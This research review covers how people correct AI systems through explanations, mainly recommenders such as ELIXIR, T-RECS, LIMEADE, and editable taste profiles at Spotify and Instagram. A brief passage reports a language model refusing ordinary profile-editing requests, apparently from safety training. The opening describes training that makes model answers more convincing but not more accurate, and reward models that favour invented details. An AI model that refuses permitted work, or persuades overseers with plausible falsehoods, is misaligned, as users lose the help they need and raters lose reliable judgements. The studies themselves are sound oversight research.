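In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged sentences on which the assisting model was unsure. Unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 60% for the model. Raters who saw the model's judgement with its evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than unassisted raters on the cases the model got wrong. Showing two outputs that argued for different judgements, as in a debate, seemed to reduce this effect.

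*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on 122 items where the AI's confidence was low. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model's answer was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. This difference did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

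Critiques may work better when the rater's task is to find fault. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested people on mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 46.1% correctly, and people who critiqued its answers reached 53.1%. At the next stage, the model's own critiques were 47.7% accurate, and people who assessed them reached 56.3%. People were more accurate than the model at both stages, but the second stage raised their accuracy by only about three points, and they still got more than 40% of the questions wrong.

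Training can make the problem worse by rewarding answers that sound right. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which such training made language models' answers more convincing to people but not more accurate. Their own tests suggest one cause. When a rewriting model added plausible invented details to answers about events that never happened, the reward model Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers 2.52 higher on average, while the language model acting as judge preferred the versions with added details in only 15.6% of cases. Raters who cannot check such details may also reward them, and a reward model trained on their ratings would learn the same mistake.

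## How do recommenders learn from feedback on their explanations?

Film sites and online shops often explain a recommendation with a line such as "recommended because you liked these". If the user dislikes the recommended film, that alone doesn't show what was wrong with the reason. *ELIXIR* (Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) gives an example in which a site recommends *Fight Club* to Alice because she liked three other films. Like *Fight Club*, *Seven Years in Tibet* stars Brad Pitt, *The Prestige* has a surprise ending, and *Pulp Fiction* is violent. Alice loves Brad Pitt and surprise endings but hates violence. She liked *Pulp Fiction* for its cast and dark comedy, despite the violence.

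If Alice only marks *Fight Club* as disliked, the site might recommend fewer films with surprise endings. Rejecting the whole explanation would be no clearer, since she did like all three films. She could fill in a form about her tastes, but few people would bother, and the site would need a list of properties as specific as "surprise ending". ELIXIR, the system in the paper, instead asks about each pair of films whether she likes or dislikes what they have in common. Alice answers "like" for the first two pairs and "dislike" for the third, without having to name a property.

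### How ELIXIR uses the answers

The system turns these answers into new recommendations in five steps:

1. **Describe the items.** Each film is a list of 20 numbers, which a program derives from the tags that users of the film site MovieLens have given it.
2. **Describe the pairs.** For a pair of films, the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and takes square roots. An entry of the result is large only if both films have that property.
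3. **Spread the answers.** The program finds the ten films closest to this combined description, forms the 45 possible pairs among them, and passes the person's answer on to the pairs that are most alike. The 621 films in the experiment make about 190,000 pairs, so direct answers would cover very few of them.
4. **Learn a shift.** From all these answers, the program learns one list of numbers, **w**, for each person.
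5. **Recommend again.** It adds **w** to every film's list, which changes how similar the films are to one another, and recomputes the recommendations.

The fourth step looks for the **w** that minimises

(1/*m*) Σ *F*(*i*, *j*) · [ cos(**v**ᵢ, **v**ⱼ) − cos(**v**ᵢ + **w**, **v**ⱼ + **w**) ] + γ |**w**|²

Here **v**ᵢ and **v**ⱼ are the lists for films *i* and *j*, and *F* is the person's answer about the pair, positive for "like" and negative for "dislike". The sum covers the *m* answered pairs, including those from step 3. The cosine measures how similar the two films are. The bracket is the old similarity minus the new one, so the total falls when the films in a liked pair move closer together or those in a disliked pair move apart. The last term keeps the shift small.

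Suppose films have only two properties, surprise and violence, with the invented values (1, 1) for *Fight Club*, (2, 0) for *The Prestige* and (0, 2) for *Pulp Fiction*. The combined description of *Fight Club* and *The Prestige* is then (1.41, 0), which contains only surprise. The combined description of *Fight Club* and *Pulp Fiction* is (0, 1.41), which contains only violence. The shift **w** = (0.5, −0.5) raises every film's surprise and lowers its violence.

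| Pair | Alice's answer | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fight Club* and *The Prestige* | Like | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| *Fight Club* and *Pulp Fiction* | Dislike | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| *The Prestige* and a gentle mystery (1.5, 0.5) | Not asked | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| *Pulp Fiction* and a gangster film (0.5, 1.5) | Not asked | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Counting only the two pairs that Alice judged, the first part of the objective is about −0.13. With γ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the total is −0.08, compared with 0 for no shift. The shift is therefore an improvement, and it also affects films that Alice was never asked about. But a single shift for all films is crude. Here it also raises the similarity between the gangster film and *The Prestige* from 0.32 to 0.55, which nothing in Alice's answers supports. Ghazimatin and Saha Roy set γ to 3, a stronger penalty that in this example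 would allow a shift of only about 0.03 in each property.

The recommendations come from a random walk over a network of people and films. An imaginary walker starts at Alice and keeps following links, and the film where the walker spends the most time, among those she has not rated, becomes the recommendation. The shares of time **p** satisfy

**p** = α **e** + (1 − α) **p** [ β *A* + (1 − β) *S* ]

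where **e** marks Alice's own position, *A* contains the links between people and films they liked, and *S* contains the links between similar films, computed with Alice's shift. With the published settings, the walker jumps back to Alice with probability α = 0.15 at each step. Otherwise the walker follows a "liked" link with probability β = 0.1 and a similarity link with probability 0.9. The program links two films only if their similarity is at least 0.7, so Alice's answer removes the link between *Fight Club* and *Pulp Fiction*.

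The explanations come from the same network. The program shows the liked films from which a walk most often reaches the recommended film, so the reasons reflect how the recommender works and a correction can act on them directly.

### What the answers of 25 students achieved

Ghazimatin and Saha Roy tested the system with 25 master's students of computer science, first on films and then on books. In each domain, each student named 50 items they liked, and the recommender suggested 30 more. It paired every suggestion with the five items that best explained it and, as a control, with the five items from the student's list that were least similar to it. The ten items appeared in random order. Each student rated the 30 suggestions and judged 300 pairs, for a total of 7,500 judgements per domain. The researchers then computed new recommendations from different parts of this feedback, and the students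 rated those too.

| Feedback used | Films: share of top five that people liked | Books: share of top five that people liked |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ratings of the suggested items | 36.8% | 33.6% |
| 30 pairs, each suggestion with its strongest explanation | 59.2% | 52.8% |
| 150 pairs, each suggestion with five explanations | 51.2% | 60.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, because both use 30 answers per person. Judging pairs was better by 22 points for films and 19 for books, and both differences are significant. Adding more pairs helped with books but not with films.

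Part of this gain comes from a weakness of the recommender. It can store a liked film as a link but has no way to store a disliked one, so it discards people's dislikes of single items, while ELIXIR uses their dislikes of pairs. The baseline, which uses item ratings alone, also depended heavily on how many numbers described each film. With 10 numbers instead of 20, it reached 52.0%, about as high as the 150 explanation pairs had reached with 20. Pair judgements were still ahead, at 71.2%.

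The control pairs test whether the second film needs to be an explanation. For films, judgements on pairs with explanations gave 51.2% and judgements on pairs with the least similar films gave 50.4%, a difference of one film in 125 (25 people with five recommendations each). When the researchers added the item ratings to the pair judgements, the figures were 54.4% and 48.8%, a difference of seven films. Ghazimatin and Saha Roy conclude that using explanations is essential, but the significance tests they report compare each method only with item ratings. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that asking about similarities helps, but weak evidence that the similar item has to be the recommender's real reason. Any judgement about what two films share probably reveals something about a person's tastes.

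The students needed ten hours per domain for the 330 judgements, or nearly two minutes each, although the paper describes the feedback as lightweight. That time included looking up films and books. People also have to see what two items share before they can judge it. In *From latent factors to language* (2025), a user study of film recommendations, participants liked explanations that mentioned films they had seen but often found those films only weakly related to the recommendation. The ELIXIR study made the comparison easier by listing the tags the two items shared.

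### Rejecting an attribute

Critiques such as "too expensive" or "less violent" are a form of feature feedback that recommenders used long before neural models adopted it. *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences* (2021) names FindMe, a system from the 1990s, as the first critiquing recommender. Early systems usually treated a critique as a rule, so someone who called a plane ticket too expensive would not see more expensive ones. Rules suit prices better than tastes, and the paper models critiques as probabilities instead.

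The early systems also needed a fixed list of attributes for every item. According to *Fast Multi-Step Critiquing for VAE-based Recommender Systems* (Antognini and Faltings, 2021), critiquing received little attention for almost a decade until Wu and colleagues revived it in 2019, using attributes extracted automatically from customers' reviews.

T-RECS, which Antognini, Musat and Faltings (2020) introduced in *Interacting with Explanations through Critiquing*, applies this idea to hotels and beers. A neural network condenses the past reviews of a user and of a hotel into one list of numbers, **z**. From **z** it predicts whether the user will like the hotel, chooses phrases that explain the match (such as "bar" or "airport") from a set of 200, and writes a sentence of justification. When the user rejects a phrase, the program does the following:

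1. It changes the entry for that phrase from 1 to 0 in the list of explaining phrases. The result, **y**\*, is the explanation the user wants.
2. It measures the error *L* between the phrases that the network predicts from **z** and those in **y**\*, and computes the gradient **g** of this error with respect to **z**.
3. It moves **z** a little in the direction that reduces the error: **z**ₜ = **z**ₜ₋₁ − ζᵗ⁻¹ **g**ₜ / |**g**ₜ|.
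4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the predicted phrases are close enough to **y**\*, or for at most 50 rounds.
5. It predicts the rating and writes the justification again from the new **z**. After doing this for every candidate hotel, it ranks them again.

Unlike ordinary training, this process keeps the network's weights fixed and changes only the program's description of this user with each hotel. Dividing by |**g**| makes the first step one unit long, and ζ, which is 0.9 for hotels, makes each later step shorter. If the score for "bar" starts at 2, a probability of 0.88, and we ignore the other phrases, the first three steps have lengths 1, 0.9 and 0.81. They reduce the score to 1, 0.1 and −0.71, and the probability to 0.73, 0.52 and 0.33. Whether the hotel then drops in the ranking depends on how much the predicted rating relied on the same part of **z**.

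### Simulated critics

Antognini and colleagues tested the critiques only by simulation. In one test, a program rejected a phrase on behalf of a user and checked whether the items explained by that phrase fell in the ranking. On average, over 5,000 user-phrase pairs, these items fell, mostly further than with earlier neural methods. This shows that critiques change the ranking as intended, but not that users would prefer the new list. Human participants judged only the explanations, and preferred the sentences T-RECS generated to those of other systems.

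A later experiment by Antognini and Faltings simulates whole conversations with M&Ms-VAE, a recommender that represents critiques and user profiles as the same kind of list of numbers and has learned how to combine them. Earlier methods averaged the two, which worked poorly over several critiques. Each simulated user has a target item that the recommender must find among 300. In every turn, the user rejects a phrase that does not apply to the target. Some users pick this phrase at random, some pick the most popular one, and others pick the one that most distinguishes the current recommendations from the target. The conversation ends when the target appears near the top of the list, or after ten turns.

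The recommenders in the comparison generally brought the target into the top 20 within six turns in more than half of the conversations. An item ranked at random would be in the top 20 of 300 about 7% of the time. M&Ms-VAE did best on three of the four datasets and processed critiques up to 25.6 times faster than the strongest earlier methods. Antognini and Faltings infer that real users are likely to find what they want quickly, but the simulated users always have a specific target and never reject a phrase that fits it. A person choosing a hotel may have no target, or may reject "bar" and then pick a hotel that has one.

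More recent work lets people critique in ordinary language. Su and Pine (2025), in *REGEN*, added critiques to Amazon reviews and trained a language model on them, which improved its recommendations. However, a program generated the critiques to lead to the next item in each customer's history, so, as with the simulated users, they contain hints about the right answer that a real customer might not give.

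### A paper recommender that people could correct

The lack of tests with people was partly due to a lack of suitable interfaces. Petrescu, Antognini and Faltings (2021) wrote in *Multi-Step Critiquing User Interface for Recommender Systems* that nobody had worked on user-friendly interfaces for critiquing explanations in the previous ten years, and they built four for hotel recommendations.

The clearest test with people comes from *LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public website that recommended computer science papers and gave four terms, such as "fairness", as reasons for each recommendation. Users could give each term a thumbs up or down, and could also ask for more or fewer papers like a given one. The recommender was a neural model with no separate weight for "fairness", so the program had to turn feedback on a term into a training example. It took the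 100 papers in which the term was most prominent, averaged the model's descriptions of them, and added the result to the user's ratings as one invented paper, marked as liked or disliked. Then it retrained the model. The method resembles the counterexamples in CAIPI, but those teach a model which feature to ignore, while the invented paper teaches it what the user wants more or less of.

In the study, 21 people each built two feeds on one topic of their choice, one with the terms and thumbs and one by rating papers only. Half started with each version, and they had up to ten minutes per feed. They then rated the top recommendations from both feeds without knowing which feed each paper came from.

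| Question | Preferred terms and thumbs | Preferred rating papers only |
|---|---|---|
| Which gave you more control? | 21 | 0 |
| Which do you trust more? | 17 | 4 |
| Which was more transparent? | 18 | 3 |
| Which was more intuitive? | 9 | 12 |

The first three differences are significant. Feeds made without term feedback scored slightly higher on both measures of quality, though not significantly so. Term feedback made people feel more in control without measurably improving their recommendations. Similarly, Wojtowicz and colleagues' participants preferred edited summaries of their film tastes, although these did not predict their choices better.

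Lee and colleagues also analysed 30 feeds from ordinary users of the website. When they pooled the results for different numbers of rated papers, adding the term feedback significantly improved the ranking of papers. The gain was largest with few ratings. With two rated papers, the ranking score rose from 0.884 to 0.899 (1 is perfect), and with ten it rose from 0.908 to 0.913. Two rated papers with term feedback produced about as good a ranking as five without it. These users had chosen to comment on terms, about four per feed, so they may have been people for whom the terms worked well.

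The participants' comments suggest practical reasons for the weak result. Ten of the 21 complained about the terms, which were often too general or repeated one another. Four found that a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down changed the feed too much.

Lee and colleagues also describe a conflict between accurate explanations and useful feedback. If a user gives "fairness" a thumbs up, more papers on fairness appear, and "fairness" becomes the main reason for most of them. These explanations are accurate but give the user nothing new to respond to. The website therefore chose which terms to show partly at random, favouring the ones that contributed most. This gave users more to correct but sometimes left out a more important reason.

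Like the EluciDebug experiment, the study cannot separate the effect of seeing the reasons from the effect of correcting them. Participants who had more trust in the version with terms had given about five more thumbs ratings on average, so the explanations alone probably don't account for their trust. But the comparison group had only four people.

### What is still missing

Recent reviews describe the path from an explanation back to the model as largely unbuilt. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation*, survey recommenders that combine text, images and sound. They find that existing work learns from explanations that people wrote in advance or from automatic scores, and that neither fully reflects how users judge the reasons they are given. They suggest three remedies:

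- training a reward model on people's choices between explanations
- inferring people's goals from which recommendations they accept, reject or modify
- letting people mark wrong attributes or irrelevant evidence, and training on the corrections

The first of these could make explanations more appealing without making them more accurate. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that language models may write persuasive but inaccurate explanations. Liang and colleagues add that a generated reason may name a real attribute of an item that had no influence on the recommendation. A user who rejects that attribute corrects the explanation but not what caused the recommendation. ELIXIR largely avoids this problem by taking its reasons from the recommender's calculation, which is harder to do when a language model writes the explanation separately.

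Recommenders built as agents search and reason in several steps before suggesting anything, so there are more places where a reason can be wrong. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) finds that these recommenders give people little control over the process and proposes letting users see the intermediate decisions and veto a line of reasoning.

Researchers also rarely measure whether a recommender does what its users ask. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, identify this gap and offer a test in which cooperating software agents check how a recommender responds to explicit guidance. Looking beyond recommenders, *Position* (2026), which argues that explainability research needs firmer foundations, lists as an open problem how to connect explanations, human feedback and model changes in a single process. Some systems store the whole user profile as text that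 people can edit, so they don't have to translate feedback on one explanation into numbers.

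## Can users steer a recommender by editing its description of them?

Users who judge a pair of films in ELIXIR, or reject a phrase about a hotel, correct a recommender one explanation at a time. They could correct more at once if the recommender kept its whole profile of them in words. Suppose Alice's film site describes her as someone who "enjoys horror, dry comedies and films with a twist". She watched the horror films only because a friend chose them, so she adds "no more horror" to the description. The effect of her edit depends on how the site turns the description into a ranking of films.

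### From scrutable user models to profiles in plain language

Readable user profiles predate language models. *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (Kay, 1994) describes software for building user models, which are the information a system stores about a person. One application recommended films and another coached people in using a text editor. The toolkit's viewing tools helped people make sure their own model was correct.

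Kay later called this property scrutability. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, Kay (2001) imagines a reader, Jane, whose electronic newspaper has inferred that she likes Flipper films. Jane should be able to look up this belief and see where it came from, such as her high ratings for other films about animals. Kay's software could show this because it recorded the sources of its beliefs. Kay thinks the strongest argument for scrutability is that users should be able to feel in control. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* (2003) tested this with a teaching system that let students change their user model. Participants could generally understand how the system had adapted the material and how to control the adaptation, but the evaluation also found serious problems in supporting them.

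Most recommenders came to store people's tastes as long lists of numbers that nobody can read. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022), Radlinski, Balog and colleagues proposed replacing these lists with a short written summary of each person's interests. One program would write the summary from the person's ratings or behaviour, and another would rank items using only that summary, so no hidden profile could outweigh a correction. The summary needs a length limit because a longer one can describe someone's tastes more accurately but takes more effort to check.

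In an example invented by Radlinski and colleagues, someone has given bad ratings to *The Hangover* and *Saving Private Ryan*. The summary describes this person as disliking romantic comedies and films about the Second World War. The person corrects it, explaining that they dislike drunken behaviour and most violence but enjoy refined romantic comedies. The recommendations change from films like *The Waterboy* to films like *Roman Holiday*. People could also use the text to describe what they want to watch in future, which their past behaviour may not show.

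### How a text becomes a ranking

Spotify now generates such profiles for millions of listeners. Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues (2026), in *Textual User Taste*, describe the process:

1. A program summarises a person's listening, including favourite artists, tracks they have hidden and the times of the week when they listen.
2. A language model turns the summary into four short texts, on music, podcasts, audiobooks and listening habits.
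3. Filters check the texts for problems such as guesses about sensitive characteristics.
4. Other programs use the texts to rank tracks or search results.
5. If the user submits a note such as "more jazz", the language model takes it into account the next time it writes the profile. Users cannot edit the text itself.

The fourth step can use an embedding model, which converts the profile and each item's description into lists of numbers so that the program can rank items by how similar their lists are to the profile's. Alternatively, a language model can read the profile and an item's description and predict a rating, or the program can use plain keyword matching. In *SciNUP*, a test with profiles of 1,000 researchers, Arustashvili and Balog (2025) found keyword matching hard to beat. The methods often returned different papers, and combining them worked best by a large margin.

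The text can also be combined with a numerical profile learned from behaviour. Fazelnia and colleagues compared these options by predicting which tracks people would play and measuring mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right track, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The numerical profile alone scored 0.956, the text alone 0.937 and the two together 0.962. Combining them gave the best predictions but weakens the guarantee that Radlinski and colleagues wanted, because numbers that the user can't see may then outweigh an edit to the text.

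### What happens to "no more horror"

An embedding model may move Alice's recommendations in the wrong direction. As an invented example, suppose the model describes texts by only two numbers, one for horror and one for comedy, and Alice's profile starts as (0.2, 1). If she adds "no more horror", her profile becomes (0.5, 1) because its text now includes the word "horror".

| Film | Similarity to the original profile | Similarity after "no more horror" |
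|---|---|---|
| Horror film (1, 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Comedy (0.1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The horror film is now closer to Alice's profile than before. The model has registered the topic of her sentence but not the "no".

Fazelnia and colleagues added requests to listeners' profiles. After requests like "more jazz", the share of the top 20 recommendations that fitted the request rose from 56% to 74%. But requests like "no electronic music" also moved recommendations towards the genre they were meant to exclude. Fazelnia and colleagues conclude that negative requests need explicit reasoning or a filter.

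Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, tested a wider range of edits to film profiles. They used 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies", and tested each on ten users. For each case they did the following:

1. A language model wrote a paragraph about the user's tastes from 50 films in their history.
2. A program added a sentence saying that the user did or did not want to see films of a certain kind.
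3. The recommender ranked the same 100 films with the original profile and with the edited one. Half of the films fitted the topic and half did not.

They scored each ranking by comparing every film that fitted the topic with every film that did not:

AUC = (pairs in which the fitting film ranks higher) / (50 × 50)

A random order scores about 0.5. After "no more horror", the score should fall, reaching 0 if every horror film ranks below all the others. The table shows the average change in the score.

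| How the system ranked films | Topics | Request for more | Request for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | All | +0.064 | +0.047 |
| Ratings predicted by a language model | All | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| | Genres | +0.110 | −0.065 |
| | Content warnings | +0.032 | −0.017 |
| The same, but told which films fit the topic | Genres | +0.166 | −0.150 |
| | Content warnings | +0.121 | −0.172 |

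The embedding method again failed on requests to see less of something. The language model moved films in the right direction, but not far. A change of −0.065 means about 160 of the 2,500 pairs switched to the order the user wanted. Someone who writes "no more horror" probably expects a much bigger effect.

Part of the problem is that the model often lacked information about what happens in a film. It received only the title and a short description, which may not mention that a dog dies, and the edit about dogs lowered the score by only 0.001. When the researchers added the missing information to the descriptions, requests to avoid films with certain content warnings had about ten times as much effect. Even then, the model still ranked many unwanted films highly. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and newer models probably contain more information about films.

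Having a language model rewrite the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence, with a change of −0.038 instead of −0.027, perhaps because a rewrite can remove statements that contradict the request. In Spotify's embedding-based test, however, adding a sentence worked better for positive requests. The best way to edit a profile therefore seems to depend on how the recommender processes it. Zhou and colleagues left out 53 content warnings because the language model often refused to write the edit or misunderstood it, probably as a result of its safety training.

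Programs wrote the edits in both studies, so the results show how recommenders respond to clear requests about a single topic. Real users may write vaguer requests or contradict themselves.

### When an edit changes the ratings but not the ranking

Training a model to predict ratings can make its rankings almost insensitive to edits to a user's profile. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, repeated a 2024 study by Ramos and colleagues, in which a language model writes a profile from a person's reviews and another model learns to predict the person's ratings from it. They reproduced the reported accuracy. They then changed a profile about romantic comedies to one about crime and mystery thrillers, and had the rating model rate 330 films, 110 each from romance, action and crime.

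| Genre | Change in average predicted rating (scale of 1 to 5) | Change in average position among the 330 films |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | +0.059 | 0.0 |
| Action | +0.066 | 3.9 places lower |
| Crime | +0.086 | 3.9 places higher |

Predicted ratings rose for all three genres, with no significant differences between them. Crime films made up 28% of the top 50 before the edit and 30% after.

To see why, we can split a predicted rating into parts:

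rating = average + effect of the profile + effect of the film + effect of the match between them

If an edit to the profile changes every film's predicted rating by the same amount, the order of the films stays the same. To move crime films above romances, the edit has to change the part of the prediction that depends on how the profile and the film combine. In a test with 25 profiles and 24 items, that part accounted for 16% of the variation in predicted ratings, and only 4% when the model saw just the titles. The model mainly used the profile to estimate how generous a rater the person was.

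Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training objective. The training data contained only items that people had chosen and reviewed, so the model was never trained on poor matches between a person and an item. In a further test, the model had to rank one item a person had liked against 99 they had never interacted with. It placed the liked item above 54% of the others on average, or 51% when it was also given descriptions, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking items by popularity gave 70%, and an older method that trains on rankings gave 81%. The original study could still report good accuracy because its test only reordered items that each person had already chosen.

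This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not train a profile-based model on rankings to confirm it. They also tested only one starting profile and two edits, which they wrote themselves. Even so, the editing experiment shows that readable profiles and accurate predictions do not guarantee that users can steer the recommendations. The paper still concludes that users can steer predictions by modifying their profiles, which its own experiments contradict.

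### Descriptions that people recognise

People can correct a profile only if they can tell whether it is right, and a profile that sounds right may not be the most useful one. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* with 64 employees of the music service Deezer. Three language models each wrote four profiles of every participant, using from 30 days to a year of their listening history. Participants rated how well these 12 profiles, and five profiles of other people, matched their own taste, without knowing which were which.

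People rated their own profiles higher than other people's. The length of the listening history made little difference, but the choice of language model mattered, possibly because of style, as some participants preferred profiles that named artists. Profiles with a lot of rap got lower ratings and those with a lot of metal got higher ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences in people's tastes.

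The researchers then used the profiles to recommend songs. Higher-rated profiles gave slightly better recommendations for two of the three language models, but the relationship was weak. Someone who edits a profile until it sounds right may therefore not get better recommendations. But the participants did not edit their profiles, and the sample was small and came from a single company.

Sguerra and colleagues suggest keeping one profile for users to read and another for the recommender to use. This could improve both, but editing the readable profile would no longer change the recommendations by itself. If Alice adds "no more horror" to the profile she reads, the site needs some way to update the one it uses to rank films.

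### Real edits on Instagram

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Meta built into Instagram and Facebook that shows people a list of their inferred interests, such as "painting" or "reality TV", and lets them add or suppress interests in their own words. A language model proposes the interests from recent activity, and the system keeps only those supported by at least three events in the person's history. The existing recommender still uses its own numerical profile, so the list covers only part of what the system has learned about someone.

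In one review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of 7,261 displayed interests as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without being interested, and 29% reflected passing interests. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) gives similar reasons for its users' complaints, including music for sleeping, music for children and shared accounts. A system that only observes behaviour can't easily tell these cases apart, which is a good reason to ask users about their interests.

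Large recommenders usually work in two stages. They first retrieve a limited set of candidates from an enormous collection and then rank them. An edit that affects only the ranking can't help if the first stage has found no videos about painting. When someone adds "painting", CLEAR therefore acts at several points:

1. **Storing the edit.** The system keeps users' edits separate from its own inferences. An edit takes precedence until the user changes it, so later inferences can't undo it.
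2. **Finding candidates.** The system searches for videos about painting by their words and by similarity. If the person's history contains related activity, it also looks for videos that people with similar behaviour have watched.
3. **Ranking.** Videos about painting temporarily get a higher score, because the recommender has little evidence yet that this person will like them.
4. **Reserving places.** A few of the top positions can be set aside for videos that match a recently added interest.
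5. **Controlling the amount.** A counter tracks how much painting the person has seen lately. The system reduces the supply when there is too much and looks for more when there is too little.

When a user suppresses an interest, a filter removes matching videos, and the system lowers the ranking of ordinary recommendations that resemble them. This avoids the embedding methods' mistake, because the system stores "less of this" as an instruction instead of having to infer it from the text.

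Among people who watched more than ten videos after adding interests, an average of 79.6% of the added interests were followed by at least one matching video that day. The recommender might have shown such videos anyway, so this figure doesn't measure how much the edits contributed. To measure that, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to five groups. The first had the full system, and each later group had one more part switched off than the group before.

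| Part switched off, in this order | Further drop in the share of new interests with a matching video that day |
|---|---|
| Higher scores in ranking | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved places at the top | 11.1 points |
| Filtering of suppressed interests | No measurable change |
| Search for matching candidates | 13.7 points |
| All of them | 33.5 points |

This is strong evidence that real edits change what people see. The order in which the researchers switched the parts off affects the size of each drop but not the total. The two measures differ slightly, but together they suggest that a little under half of the new interests would have received a matching video without any of these parts. The test is also easy to pass, since one matching video is enough, and Meta used its own software to identify matches. A separate check with a different AI model confirmed the match in 87.2% of sampled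 cases.

The evidence on suppression is weaker. In another randomised test, Guo and colleagues compared the filter alone with the filter plus lower ranking for similar videos. Adding the lower ranking reduced the reappearance of suppressed interests by 11.8% on the same day and by 24.0% after 28 days. These are relative changes, and the paper doesn't report how often suppressed interests still reappeared or compare the filter with no filter. The results therefore don't show how close someone like Alice, who wants to see no more horror, would get to that goal.

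It is also unclear how much people liked the results. They gave a "like" to 11.55% of videos that matched an interest they had added, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos within three seconds slightly more often and spent 10% less time on them. People may ask for things they value but don't watch for long, or the system may have picked weaker videos to fulfil the request. The question remains open because these figures compare different videos shown to the same people and don't come from a randomised test.

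### Controls that platforms offer

Many people can now use such controls. Instagram calls its version Your Algorithm and explains how it works in *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). Spotify lets people flag mistakes in its description of them and ask for more or less of something. It announced the feature in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Spotify lets you edit your own algorithm with new Taste Profile feature* (2026).

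| | Instagram: Your Algorithm | Spotify: Taste Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | US from December 2025, later worldwide in English | Beta for paying users, starting in New Zealand |
| What people see | A summary of their inferred topics, written by AI | A description of their tastes and listening habits |
| What they can do | Ask for more or less of a topic, or add a new one | Say what is wrong, or ask for more or less of something |
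| What it affects | Feed, Reels and Explore | The home page |

Instagram also labels recommendations that come from one of these interests, for example "From Running", and people can click the label to change their preferences. Spotify's older controls instead change how much a person's listening counts. Spotify has let people exclude playlists from their profile since 2023 and later added individual tracks, which reduces the effect of past and future plays. This is useful for listening that doesn't reflect a person's taste, such as a child's favourite song, and they don't have to describe anything in words.

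An editable profile lets people control only the kinds of preference that the company has chosen to represent. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, reports that people can use Instagram's control to adjust topics but not to see more posts from accounts they follow. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, also describes opting in or out of topics.

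The figures on how well these controls work come from the companies. Guo and colleagues cite one outside investigation, a 2022 report for the Mozilla Foundation by Ricks and McCrosky, whose title describes YouTube's user controls as "ineffective". That report predates the controls described here and covers a different platform. To test the newer controls, outside researchers would need to compare pairs of accounts with similar histories, where only one user in each pair had made an edit. Counting matching videos on a single account would include videos that the recommender would have shown without the edit.

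## Do explanations make people's feedback more useful?

Many systems that let people correct a model's reasons ended up with better models, but that doesn't show that people needed to see the reasons. Alice might have told her mail program to ignore Bob's name even if it had never displayed the name as evidence, because she knows he writes to her about two different topics. To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to give two groups the same way of correcting a model, show the explanation to only one group, and compare the resulting models on new data.

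The people have to be real, too, since a simulated user can't show whether reading a reason changes what a person says.

The table lists what researchers can conclude from different designs if one group ends up with a better model.

| What differs between the groups | What a better model in one group shows |
|---|---|
| Only the explanation | Seeing the reasons made people's feedback more useful |
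| Only the kind of feedback | One kind of feedback teaches the model more |
| Both, in every combination | How much each contributes, and whether explanations help more with one kind of feedback |
| Both at once | The package helped, but not which part of it |

The EluciDebug experiment had the design in the last row, since one group got explanations and word feedback and the other got neither. Gu and colleagues kept the feedback the same, and their teachers did better after seeing sampled runs, but those runs showed a robot's behaviour, not its reasons. In the ELIXIR study, judgements about films from the recommender's real explanation worked about as well as judgements about dissimilar films.

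Researchers also can't rely on people's impressions of whether a model improved. In the two text experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, 238 people reviewed a classifier's decisions on textbook passages, and all of them saw the five words that contributed most to each decision. The classifier never changed and was right 80% of the time in every round. Every group, including those who gave no feedback, rated it more accurate at the end than after the first round. In a third experiment, people checked whether a program had found the faces in photographs. Its accuracy also stayed at 80%, but people's ratings fell.

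### Two experiments that varied both

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, came closest to the full comparison. They ran two experiments, each with 180 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined they were testing a program to help them sort their boss's email. The program was a naive Bayes classifier that labelled messages as about hockey or baseball, the same two topics as in the EluciDebug experiment.

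Everyone reviewed the same 20 messages. Half of the participants saw each prediction with the three words that mattered most to it, and half saw only the prediction. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named the three words they thought were most useful for classifying the message, along with the topic those words indicated. This made six groups of about 30 people.

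After the study, the researchers built an updated classifier from each person's feedback. They either added the labelled messages to the training data or raised the weight of each named word by 20% for the chosen topic and lowered it by 20% for the other. If a weight is the word's probability in a topic, naming a word once multiplies its odds in favour of the chosen topic by 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, so a word that favoured hockey by 2 to 1 would favour it by 3 to 1 after being named for hockey.

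The classifier had learned from 16 messages in the first experiment and 200 in the second. The researchers tested the updated versions on 796 other messages.

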